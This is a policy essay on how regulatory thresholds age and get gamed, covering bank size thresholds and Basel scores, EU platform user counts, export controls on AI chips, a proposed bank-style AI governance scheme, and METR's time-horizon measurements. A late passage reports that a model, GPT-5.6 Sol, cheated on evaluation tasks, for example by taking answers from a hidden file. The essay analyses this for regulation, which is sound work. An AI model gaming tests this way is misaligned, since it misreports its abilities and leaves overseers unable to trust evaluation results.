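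In January 2026 Bowman suggested indexing bank thresholds to nominal GDP, the value of a country's output at current prices. Two estimates of the effect differ because they start from different dates. *Bowman's GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%*, a Risk.net analysis, counts growth since the Federal Reserve last updated the thresholds. Vivek Juneja, a bank analyst quoted by Banking Dive, counted from the end of 2018 and got 49%. The highest threshold, $700 billion, would rise to $993 billion under the first estimate and $1,043 billion under the second.

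Reuters' *US Fed plans to raise bank oversight thresholds, sources say* (2026) reported in September that the Federal Reserve planned to raise that threshold to close to $1 trillion and to raise the starting point for some other rules from $100 billion to about $150 billion. In testimony on 1 December, Bowman described a proposal, then still in development, to index fixed-dollar thresholds in the Federal Reserve's own rules every five years, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026). She said some of these thresholds had not changed in four decades.

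Banks, like merging companies, plan around fixed thresholds. Juneja believes that US Bancorp has been selling assets to delay reaching $700 billion, and Reuters' sources said that medium-sized banks had put off mergers for fear of crossing a threshold. Raising the thresholds would relieve the banks now closest to them, but other banks would eventually approach the new figures.

Indexing also preserves the judgement behind the original thresholds. If the 2018 law left the rules for medium-sized banks too weak, indexing the thresholds based on it will keep those rules equally weak as the economy grows. A bank with $209 billion in assets would remain above the planned $150 billion threshold but still face lighter requirements than under the 2010 law.

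### Scoring banks against each other

For the largest international banks, regulators use shares instead of dollar amounts. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors that sets global banking standards, scores each bank in five equally weighted categories:

- size
- connections with other financial institutions
- how hard it would be to replace the bank's services
- complexity
- activity across borders

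In each category, the Committee divides the bank's activity by the total for a sample of the world's largest banks. It averages the five shares and expresses the result in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. A bank that scores at least 130 counts as globally systemically important and must hold extra capital, starting at 1% of its risk-weighted assets and increasing at higher scores. National supervisors can also use their judgement to add a bank that scores below 130.

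A bank just above the cutoff might reduce its derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset, such as a currency) shortly before year-end. Derivatives are one of three equally weighted indicators of complexity. If the bank cuts its share of the world total from 2.4% to 1.8%, its complexity share falls by a third of the difference, or 0.2 percentage points.

| Category | Share in November | Share on 31 December |
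|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.60% | 1.60% |
| Connections | 1.50% | 1.50% |
| Difficulty of replacement | 0.90% | 0.90% |
| Complexity | 1.65% | 1.45% |
| Cross-border activity | 1.00% | 1.00% |
| Average | 1.33% | 1.29% |
| Score | 133 | 129 |

If the score uses only year-end figures, a bank can avoid the surcharge by cutting its derivatives before year-end and rebuilding them in January. Economists call this window dressing. In a 2019 working paper for the European Central Bank, Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and Wedow found signs of it among European banks. Berry, Khan and Rezende of the Federal Reserve reported in 2020 that the largest American banks lowered their scores mainly by cutting derivatives in the fourth quarter. In March 2024, the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year, so that a brief reduction would have little effect.

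The Committee doesn't have to raise its cutoff as banking grows, because if every bank grows by 5%, their shares stay the same. It reviews the method every three years, and in 2018 it added an indicator for trading volume. But if the example bank stays the same size while worldwide totals grow by 4%, its score falls from 133 to about 128, and it drops below the cutoff without becoming any safer. Similarly, if a compute threshold were set relative to the largest training run, existing AI models would drop below it as that run grew.

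American regulators calculate a second score that uses fixed coefficients instead of the worldwide totals. A bank can predict this score without knowing what its rivals will do, but inflation and economic growth push it up over time, so it needs indexing, which a relative score does not. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve proposed to index the coefficients every year and to average some of the indicators, according to RegAlert's *Regulatory Capital Rule* (2026). By December the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise the surcharge rules.

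### A share of the population

The EU's Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms, imposes its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. Legislators meant this to be 10% of the EU's population and wrote the ratio into Article 33. If the population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level, the Commission must adopt a delegated act that resets the threshold to 10% of the new population, rounded to the nearest million.

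The EU had about 447 million people in 2020, so its population would have to reach about 470 million or fall to about 425 million for the Digital Services Act's threshold to change. The population has stayed close to 450 million, and the threshold has stayed at 45 million. The Digital Services Act sets out in advance when the threshold changes and by how much. The AI Act also relies on delegated acts, but it leaves both decisions to the Commission.

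This is possible because population is easy to measure and changes slowly, and because the law addresses a platform's influence on society as a whole. Companies dispute the user counts instead. Zalando, a German online fashion shop, had more than 83 million monthly users but argued that only about 31 million had seen offers from outside sellers, which are the part of its site that counts as a platform. In September 2025 the EU's General Court upheld the Commission's decision to apply the law to Zalando, because the company could not show which users had seen those offers. Regulators who counted the users of AI models would probably face similar disputes.

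### Bank-style indicators for frontier AI

In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes adapting the Basel rules to AI models that developers use internally. Macro-prudential rules address risks that build up across an industry, such as the same weakness appearing in several companies' models. Developers would report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to a government coordinator, which would pass the reports to the groups responsible for responding. Three indicators would determine how strictly a developer must control each model.

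The first indicator, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend:

ECAR = C × A × R

C is effective training compute. A measures the model's autonomy and R its reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely used model in the industry. Mehta's example is an internal research agent with C = 3 × 10^26, A = 0.70 and R = 0.15. Their product is 3.15 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed little about the agent's tools, so the regulator uses the upper estimates, A = 0.85 and R = 0.25. The result, 6.4 × 10^25, puts the model in the strictest tier, which starts at 5 × 10^25. This gives developers a useful incentive to disclose more.

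The formula has weaknesses already familiar from compute thresholds and the Basel scores. The table changes one thing at a time in Mehta's example.

| Change | ECAR | In the strictest tier? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Fuller disclosure confirms A = 0.70 and R = 0.15 | 3.15 × 10^25 | No |
| A rival releases a model twice as autonomous as any before it | 3.2 × 10^25 | No |
| The developer builds an equally capable model with a sixth of the compute | 1.1 × 10^25 | No |

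Only the second row is a good reason to relax the controls. In the third, the agent can do what it could before, but its autonomy score halves because the comparison has changed. Mehta considers this re-anchoring appropriate for a measure of the whole industry, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether one model may connect to the internet.

The last row assumes that C is the raw operation count. The word "effective" suggests an adjustment for better algorithms, which would solve the problem in principle. But Anson Ho's interval for yearly efficiency gains runs from 2 to 50 times. If the regulator has to use the upper end, the score could be 25 times higher than at the lower end.

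The second indicator counts hours of adversarial testing, weighted by the testers' independence and access to the model. In the example, the developer's own staff did most of the testing, so 1,680 hours count as only 588, below the minimum of 1,000. The developer could reach the minimum with about 840 more hours from outside contractors or 1,370 from its own staff, whether or not they found anything. Mehta proposes to discount repeated tests of the same weakness, but hours still measure effort more than safety. The third indicator scores how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use.

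Mehta says that the thresholds and weights are illustrative and that a pilot would have to calibrate them. He also says the scheme needs receptive governments, measurable indicators, compliant developers, and a legal basis for the coordinating agencies. That legal basis is doubtful in the United States. Mehta suggests the Center for AI Standards and Innovation as technical evaluator, but acknowledges that it has no power to require incident reports.

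He also acknowledges where the comparison with banking fails. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but AI capability has no equivalent accounts. Investors and other banks constantly reassess a bank's risk, and a central bank can lend to it in a crisis, but no comparable institution can step in after a dangerous model spreads.

Mehta relies especially heavily on the comparison with banks in proposing to tighten AI controls when capabilities advance quickly and relax them when progress slows. Banks must build up extra capital when lending grows unusually fast, and regulators can release it in a downturn so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending. But a slowdown in AI progress does not make existing models less dangerous, and relaxing the controls does not help anyone absorb a loss. Mehta's political argument, that companies and governments may tolerate rules for longer if the rules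 sometimes loosen, is better.

The proposal's most useful feature is that poor scores lead directly to restrictions. In Mehta's example, the agent loses its ability to change production software until an independent audit is complete, and the developer cannot give it more users or tools. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors issued many warnings, but no comparable restriction took effect automatically when the bank left them unresolved. A regulator could adopt this feature without the ECAR formula, for example by suspending a model's access to critical systems whenever a serious test finding is not resolved by a deadline.

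## Export controls on computers and chips: replacing the metric itself

Bank regulators added an indicator to their score for the largest banks. American export officials have gone further and replaced the quantity they measure, first for computers and later for AI chips. An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sells certain goods abroad, and the government used this power against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. To control computers, officials need a number that separates machines useful for designing weapons from office computers, although both get faster every year.

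### Counting theoretical operations

In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to control exports of the ten or so fastest computers, which they listed by name. In 1991 they replaced the list with a threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and in early 1994 the United States raised it to 1,500 MTOPS. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study partly funded by the Commerce Department, recounts this history. Officials could calculate the metric, Composite Theoretical Performance, from the hardware alone. It combined the speeds of a computer's processors into one figure and adjusted for word length, the number of bits handled in one operation.

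The thresholds went out of date quickly. In the early 1990s, ordinary computers rated above 12.5 MTOPS, about the speed of an Intel 486 chip, needed an export licence. By mid-1993, according to Washington Monthly, manufacturers were preparing to mass-produce 200-MTOPS machines. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) had already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete and suggested indexing them, but the government kept raising them in steps.

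In November 1997 Congress made those steps more formal by requiring the president to send it a report before raising the licensing threshold for a group of countries that included China, India and Russia. According to GAO, which audits the government for Congress, the report had to assess how military uses of the computers that would no longer need a license would affect national security. By 2006 the president had to give Congress 60 days' notice.

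The threshold was 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) raised it to 85,000, and in January 2002 the president announced an increase to 190,000, almost seven times the level 17 months earlier. At that pace the threshold would rise by about 25% in 60 days, so the notice period itself caused little delay.

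GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that the president's report justifying the last threshold increase focused on how widely available the affected computers were, and called for a more thorough analysis. Availability is only half of the test that Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart had proposed seven years earlier.

### When a threshold makes sense

Goodman and colleagues argued that controls on computers depend on three premises: some important military work requires powerful computers, hostile countries are capable of doing that work, and officials can keep the computers from them. The policy has no purpose if either of the first two is false, and it can't work if the third is false.

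They turned these premises into a range for the threshold. The lower limit, U, is the performance of the most powerful computer that officials can no longer control, because manufacturers sell it in large numbers through many dealers or because buyers can easily expand a smaller model. If a hostile country already has something faster, that machine sets the lower limit instead. The upper limit, A, is the least computing power that will do the dangerous work. A threshold T makes sense if

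U ≤ T ≤ A

To find A, Goodman and colleagues asked weapons designers and military engineers for the smallest computer that would do each job. One group of research and development tasks started at about 7,000 MTOPS. A group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. The table compares both figures with the team's estimates of U.

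| Year | Most powerful uncontrollable computer (MTOPS) | Range that protects the 7,000 group | Range that protects the 10,000 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | 4,200 to 7,000 | 4,200 to 10,000 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | 4,800 to 7,000 | 4,800 to 10,000 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | None | 7,600 to 10,000 |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | None | None |

In 1995 a threshold of 6,000 MTOPS would have passed the test. By 1997 buyers could get a 7,000 MTOPS computer elsewhere, which was enough for the first group of uses. Keeping the threshold at 6,000 would then have burdened American companies without stopping anyone. Officials could still protect the second group by raising the threshold to, say, 8,000. Once the performance available elsewhere (U) exceeds what the most demanding known use requires, no threshold is valid and the control loses its justification.

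A new use that needs more computing power can reopen the range. The study described a planned sonar system that would need at least 120,000 MTOPS, so the last row of the table does not mean that every control would fail by 2000. But the computing power needed for an existing task gradually falls as software improves, while uncontrollable computers get faster. The same two trends affect AI compute thresholds, since wider availability raises U and more efficient algorithms lower A.

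The limits are hard to measure. Goodman and colleagues had about three months for the study and admitted that whether officials can control a machine is partly a matter of judgement. They found that most military uses already needed less computing power than officials could control, and that many research tasks needed under 1,000 MTOPS. The study's estimate of the level below which controls would be ineffectual changed over time and was 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS for mid-1995, but GAO's 1998 summary gave it as a fixed 7,000.

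*Building on the Basics* called for a new analysis at least every 12 months. According to a Georgia Tech web page for the study, it shaped the changes that President Bill Clinton announced in October 1995. A follow-up, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker, because uses that satisfied all three premises were getting hard to find.

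### From MTOPS to weighted teraflops

Raising the threshold could not correct an error in how the metric ranked computers. By the early 2000s, anyone could connect ordinary processors into a cluster that scored as well as a specialised supercomputer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old metric imprecisely equated the two, although specialised vector computers, which apply one instruction to a whole row of numbers, were more useful for military work. The old metric also counted operations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do quickly to handle video and sound. Counting these operations could overstate the processors' value for scientific work by a factor of two.

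The Bureau, part of the Commerce Department, replaced the metric with Adjusted Peak Performance:

APP = 0.9 × V + 0.3 × N

The metric was 0.9V + 0.3N, where V is the speed of a computer's vector processors and N the speed of its other processors, both in trillions of 64-bit operations per second. The licensing threshold was 0.75. A vector computer reached it at about 0.83 trillion operations per second (0.75 / 0.9), while a cluster of ordinary processors reached it at 2.5 trillion (0.75 / 0.3). The government chose 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters already performed at that level, which is the availability half of the Goodman test. It also considered what American defence laboratories used.

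Other candidate metrics would have captured more of what makes a computer useful, such as memory speed or the speed of connections between processors. The Bureau rejected them because they were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers. It also had to convert several older thresholds to the new metric. For each one, it found a chip with that score under the old formula, calculated the chip's score under the new one and rounded up. For example, it used an Intel 386, which scored about 6 MTOPS, to set a new threshold of 0.00001.

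People had been suggesting alternatives since 1999, but the new rule did not take effect until April 2006. The United States first had to persuade the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls. It proposed the new threshold in April 2005, the group agreed in December, and the president notified Congress in February 2006. A later increase took longer to reach Congress. The group agreed to it in December 2009, and the president's report is dated February 2011, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

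Officials repeatedly raised the main thresholds but forgot to update a figure of 500 MTOPS in another section of the regulations. The 2006 rule that introduced the new formula also contained errors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Corrections to Rule That Implemented the New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2007) fixed them, but three months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2007) had to undo an unintended change that the corrections had made.

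### The AI chip rule of October 2022

Developers train AI models mostly with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a 64-bit metric is a poor guide to an AI chip. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau released a separate test for chips going to China. A chip needed a licence if it met both of these conditions:

- its operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bits in each operation came to at least 4,800
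- it could exchange at least 600 gigabytes a second with other chips.

Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) gives the second condition and lists 21 October, two weeks after the announcement, as the date the control began. Interconnect speed, the rate at which chips exchange data, matters because developers split the training of a large model across thousands of chips that constantly share results.

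Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. In November 2022 the company began offering Chinese customers the A800, which has the A100's processing performance but an interconnect of 400 gigabytes a second. The next year it added the H800, a version of its faster H100 with a similarly reduced interconnect. Both were legal to sell without a licence. Nvidia had reduced the interconnect speed, which was the easier limit to stay under, and kept the processing speed that customers wanted most.

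In January 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the rule to Macau, reopened comments until the end of the month and promised an update. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) followed on 25 October and took effect on 17 November. In it, the Bureau said it had learned that some uncontrolled chips were nearly as good for training AI models as the controlled ones.

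### Performance density

The 2023 rule dropped the interconnect limit and used two other quantities. Total processing performance (TPP) is a clearer version of the earlier calculation, since companies had complained that they could calculate the 2022 figure in several ways:

TPP = 2 × M × b

M is the number of multiply-and-add steps per second, in trillions, and b is the number of bits. The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Performance density divides the result by the area of the chip in square millimetres:

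density = TPP / area

An A800 performs 156 trillion of these steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. Its area is 826 mm², which gives a density of 4,992 / 826 = 6.0. The 2022 rule did not cover it because of its interconnect. The 2023 rule requires a licence for a data-centre chip if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. The A800 meets both tests.

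The density test is meant to stop buyers from replacing one controlled chip with several smaller ones. A chip half the size of an A800 would have half its TPP but the same density.

| Chip | TPP | Interconnect (GB/s) | Density | 2022 rule | 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | None needed | Licence |
| Half an A800 (imaginary) | 2,496 | 200 | 6.0 | None needed | Licence |
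| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | None needed | None needed |

The rule also created a middle band, for which exporters to China could notify the Bureau and wait 25 days for objections. A chip falls in this band if its TPP is between 2,400 and 4,800 and its density between 1.6 and 5.92, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density between 3.2 and 5.92. These overlapping limits make evasion expensive. A designer who wanted to sell a chip with a TPP of 4,700 without notifying the Bureau would have to spread it over more than 2,900 mm², about three and a half times the area of an A100.

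Nvidia found a remaining gap in the 2023 rule, which did not count memory speed. Its H20 has a TPP of 2,368, 1.3% below the 2,400 limit, and a density below 3.2. It is much slower than an H100 at calculation but has faster memory, which is especially useful for running a finished model because the chip must repeatedly read the model's weights. In April 2025, about 17 months after the density rule took effect, the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence for the H20 as well, but let sales resume that summer.

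Chip designers can keep a chip's score below the control threshold, much as companies kept merger prices just under the reporting threshold. If the formula leaves out a quantity that customers value, designers can improve that quantity to make up for the lower score. Adding every useful quantity to the formula would close more of these gaps, but the rule would be harder to apply and would cover more ordinary products.

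The Bureau has since extended its controls to parts and manufacturers. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* reports that a December 2024 rule covered high-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory used in AI chips. A January 2025 rule addressed due diligence by the factories that make and package chips. Certain advanced chips are now presumed to be controlled, whatever performance the designer claims, unless the manufacturer can rebut that presumption.

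### The H200: the same metric, a different policy

An exporter needs a licence to sell a chip that crosses the threshold, and officials decide whether to grant it. Nvidia's H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, more than three times the threshold. Until January 2026, their default was to refuse applications to sell it to China.

President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) describes the 15 January rule that put this into effect. Officials would judge applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case. Exports to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, independent laboratories in the United States had to test the chips, and the government would collect a 25% tariff.

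Using licensing records, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, had pressed his staff to speed up approvals. A published metric gives little protection against this kind of pressure if officials still have discretion over licensing.

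Few of the chips reached mainland China. Kessler told Congress in July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries the Chinese government had allowed. By November, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping its licensed chips to China, without explaining why.

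China's reluctance to buy H200s could mean that its own chips have become good enough, which would raise the lower limit in the Goodman test and weaken the case for control. But Beijing also restricts imports to help domestic manufacturers, so the unsold chips are weak evidence of what those manufacturers can make.

### Counting computing power that customers rent

A Chinese developer can use controlled chips without importing them by renting time in a data centre abroad. On 16 November 2026 the Bureau released an interim rule that counts this access. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give companies based in China and certain other countries more than 12 million "aggregate TPP". That is the combined computing power of about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets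 Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

Adding up TPP suits AI better than judging chips one at a time, because developers train large models on many chips together. It also makes the export threshold easier to compare with those in AI laws. Twelve million TPP equals 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At full speed, a customer could complete 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold, in about five months, and 10^26 in about four years, though real training runs are slower. The export threshold limits training at the frontier but still allows models that are large by the standards of 2024 and efficient newer ones.

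The rule counts digitally linked data centres as one, so an operator cannot stay under the threshold by dividing its chips among connected buildings. A customer might still try to rent just under the threshold from each of several unrelated operators. If a data centre can't show who owns or controls its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows a licence is required, which gives operators a strong reason to check. The licensing requirement does not apply to computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products or videos.

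### Gains and costs of interim rules

An interim final rule takes effect before the agency answers public comments, and the agency can revise it afterwards. The 2018 Export Control Reform Act lets the Bureau issue controls this way without first proposing them. The Bureau argued in 2023 that a six-month delay to its first chip rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. It later received 43 comments on the rule, covering 78 topics, and used them to simplify its formula and replace a vague catch-all clause with a list of covered products.

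The ordinary procedure could take more than two years even when nobody objected. In June 2002 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2004) asked whether to change a threshold for exports of computer technology and software. All four replies supported a change, but the final rule took effect only in November 2004.

| Correction | Start | New rule in effect | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for computer technology | Inquiry, June 2002 | November 2004 | 29 months |
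| MTOPS replaced by APP | Alternatives suggested from 1999 | April 2006 | About 7 years |
| Interconnect limit replaced by density | First chip rule, October 2022 | November 2023 | 13 months |
| Control on rented computing power | Comments invited, October 2023 | November 2026 | About 37 months |

Thirteen months is quick for a change of metric, but Nvidia had needed only about a month to offer a chip that avoided the old metric. The speed also led to some confusion. One company complained that the Bureau did not seem ready to explain its own rule in October 2022, and in February 2025 the Bureau had to correct its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) a month after publishing it. Still, the slower change of 2006 also needed two corrections, so a longer procedure does not reliably prevent mistakes.

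The last row shows that legal power alone does not produce a fast update. The Bureau knew in 2023 that Chinese companies were using data centres abroad. The Biden administration issued a broader rule in January 2025, but it was never enforced, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded it.

Congress may limit the Bureau's discretion. In early December lawmakers were trying to add chip controls to the annual defence bill, and one proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. This would prevent a repeat of the H200 approvals. If Congress also wrote the technical definition of those chips into the statute, the Bureau could no longer change the metric as it did in 2023, and chip designers would have a fixed threshold to design around.

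## METR's time horizon and Epoch's index: keeping one scale while the tests change

Export officials can calculate a chip's score from its specifications, but testers have to give an AI model tasks to learn what it can do. The best models soon solve nearly all of these tasks. A benchmark is then called saturated, because the scores are too high to tell the best systems apart. Many leading benchmarks reach this point within two years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked.

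A capability threshold in a law needs a scale that stays the same when testers replace the tasks. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures a task's difficulty by the hours a human needs to complete it. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a statistical index, and researchers advising the European Commission have proposed a simpler composite score.

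### The 50% time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them on each task and averages the times of their successful attempts. A model tries each task several times. METR fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The time horizon doesn't measure how long a model can work unattended, and models usually finish these tasks several times faster than people.

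METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve, a logistic function, which can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, h the 50% horizon, and β the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for t gives the horizon at any level of reliability:

t = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% this is h × (1/4)^(1/β). The table compares two imaginary models that both have a 50% horizon of four hours.

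| Time a person needs | Success rate, β = 1 | Success rate, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% | 84% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 70% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% | 30% |
| **80% horizon** | **1 hour** | **24 minutes** |

A model's success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, so raising it from 50% to 80% requires much shorter tasks. The 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon for the first model and a tenth for the second. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a ratio close to the second model's. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 12 hours and its 80% horizon at just over one hour.

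Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, objects that 50% is a low bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, he points out that the same tasks still leave plenty of room to measure improvement beyond the best models if the bar is 80% or 95%. An employer should probably prefer the stricter figure. A regulator worried about misuse has more reason to use 50%, because an attacker can often try again. But retrying helps less than one would expect from a 50% success rate. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at about a third, so it might complete only two-thirds of them even with unlimited attempts.

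### Two revisions in three months

In January 2026, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also corrected 53 existing tasks or their human completion times. When it retested 14 unchanged models, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

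Suppose a law had required a review of any model with a 50% horizon of 24 hours or more. That threshold would have been sensible in early 2026, since *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by an AI forecaster, gave 24 hours as the median guess for the best model at the end of the year. If a model had a horizon of 16 hours on the old tasks, and its horizon rose on the new tasks by the same proportion as GPT-5's, it would have reached almost 25 hours and come under the law.

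At the same time, METR changed the harness, which is the software around a model during a test, including its tools, memory, retries and budget. On the old tasks, the new harness lowered the estimate for OpenAI's o3 from 94 to 78 minutes and raised the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 122 to 164. Much of this may be chance, but o3 performed significantly better with the old harness. A statute that sets a threshold in hours would also have to specify the harness.

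In March, METR corrected how it fits its curves. It had been penalizing steep curves, which made the fitted curves too shallow and inflated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. Removing the penalty cut recent values by up to 20%. A model at 29 hours could have fallen to about 23, giving its developer a good argument that it should be released from its duties.

METR also found that a better performance can produce a lower score. When it changed Opus 4.6's results so that the model solved every task under 15 minutes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. A developer just above a legal threshold could therefore get below it by fixing the model's failures on easy tasks. METR tested curves that are less sensitive to these failures and found that they lowered the 50% horizons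 of recent models by up to 35%.

The selection of tasks matters even more. Without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon falls to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the model is simply good at a few of them that involve optimising AI code. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5 to 66 hours.

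### The top of the scale

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the enlarged set of tasks as "nearly saturated". In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long. To place a model on the scale, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it solves, and it had almost run out of harder tasks.

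Long tasks are expensive to add because someone has to pay experts to spend days on them. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. It calculates that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so a task rated at 24 hours could take a person anywhere from 6 to 96 hours. Correcting for this noise might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by another 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of that figure.

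In June, cheating made it hard to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model cheats when it gets credit without doing the work, for instance by exploiting a fault in the scoring program. METR searches the records of each run for signs of cheating, and several people review the suspicious runs. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its standard harness. According to Research & Development World, METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust.

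| Measurement | 50% horizon (interval) | Above a 24-hour line? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, old tasks | 4.8 hours (1.8 to 21) | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5, new tasks | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12) | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours (5 to 66) | Only at the top of the interval |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | Unknown |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating discarded | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Yes, but not at the bottom of the interval |
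| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Yes |

No single rule for scoring cheating is safe to write into law on its own. If cheating counts as failure, a developer who wants to stay below the threshold has less reason to train its model not to cheat. Counting cheating as success credits a model with a 20-hour task when it only found the answer in a hidden file. Discarding the runs with cheating removed the evidence on several long tasks, which is why the top of the interval exceeds five years of full-time work. Since crossing a screening threshold leads only to closer scrutiny, a regulator could reasonably examine any model that exceeds it under at least one of these rules. The statute would also have to specify whether the estimate or one end of its interval is compared with the threshold.

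OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on Sol before publication, because METR had received sensitive information. The settlement that protects PJM's market monitor forbids this kind of review.

METR published a further update on 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that takes judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Longer tasks raise the ceiling of the scale, and open-ended tasks make it more realistic, but people have to grade the open-ended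 tasks and can disagree.

### Hours on the test and hours at work

A stable scale is useful to a regulator only if it has construct validity, meaning it measures the ability it is said to measure. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that we learn almost nothing of substance from METR's scale, because the tasks are contrived and the people METR timed are a small and biased sample. METR partly agrees, acknowledging that its tasks are tidier than real work and that its human times probably overstate how long someone already familiar with a project would need. An hour on METR's scale is closer to an hour of a new employee's work.

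Equal increases in time horizon also do not represent equal increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026) estimated how hard 228 tasks are for 26 AI models and compared this with the human times in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. A model therefore has to improve much less to go from 3 to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A law that set its threshold at, say, ten times the horizon of a named older model would require more or less progress depending on that model's horizon.

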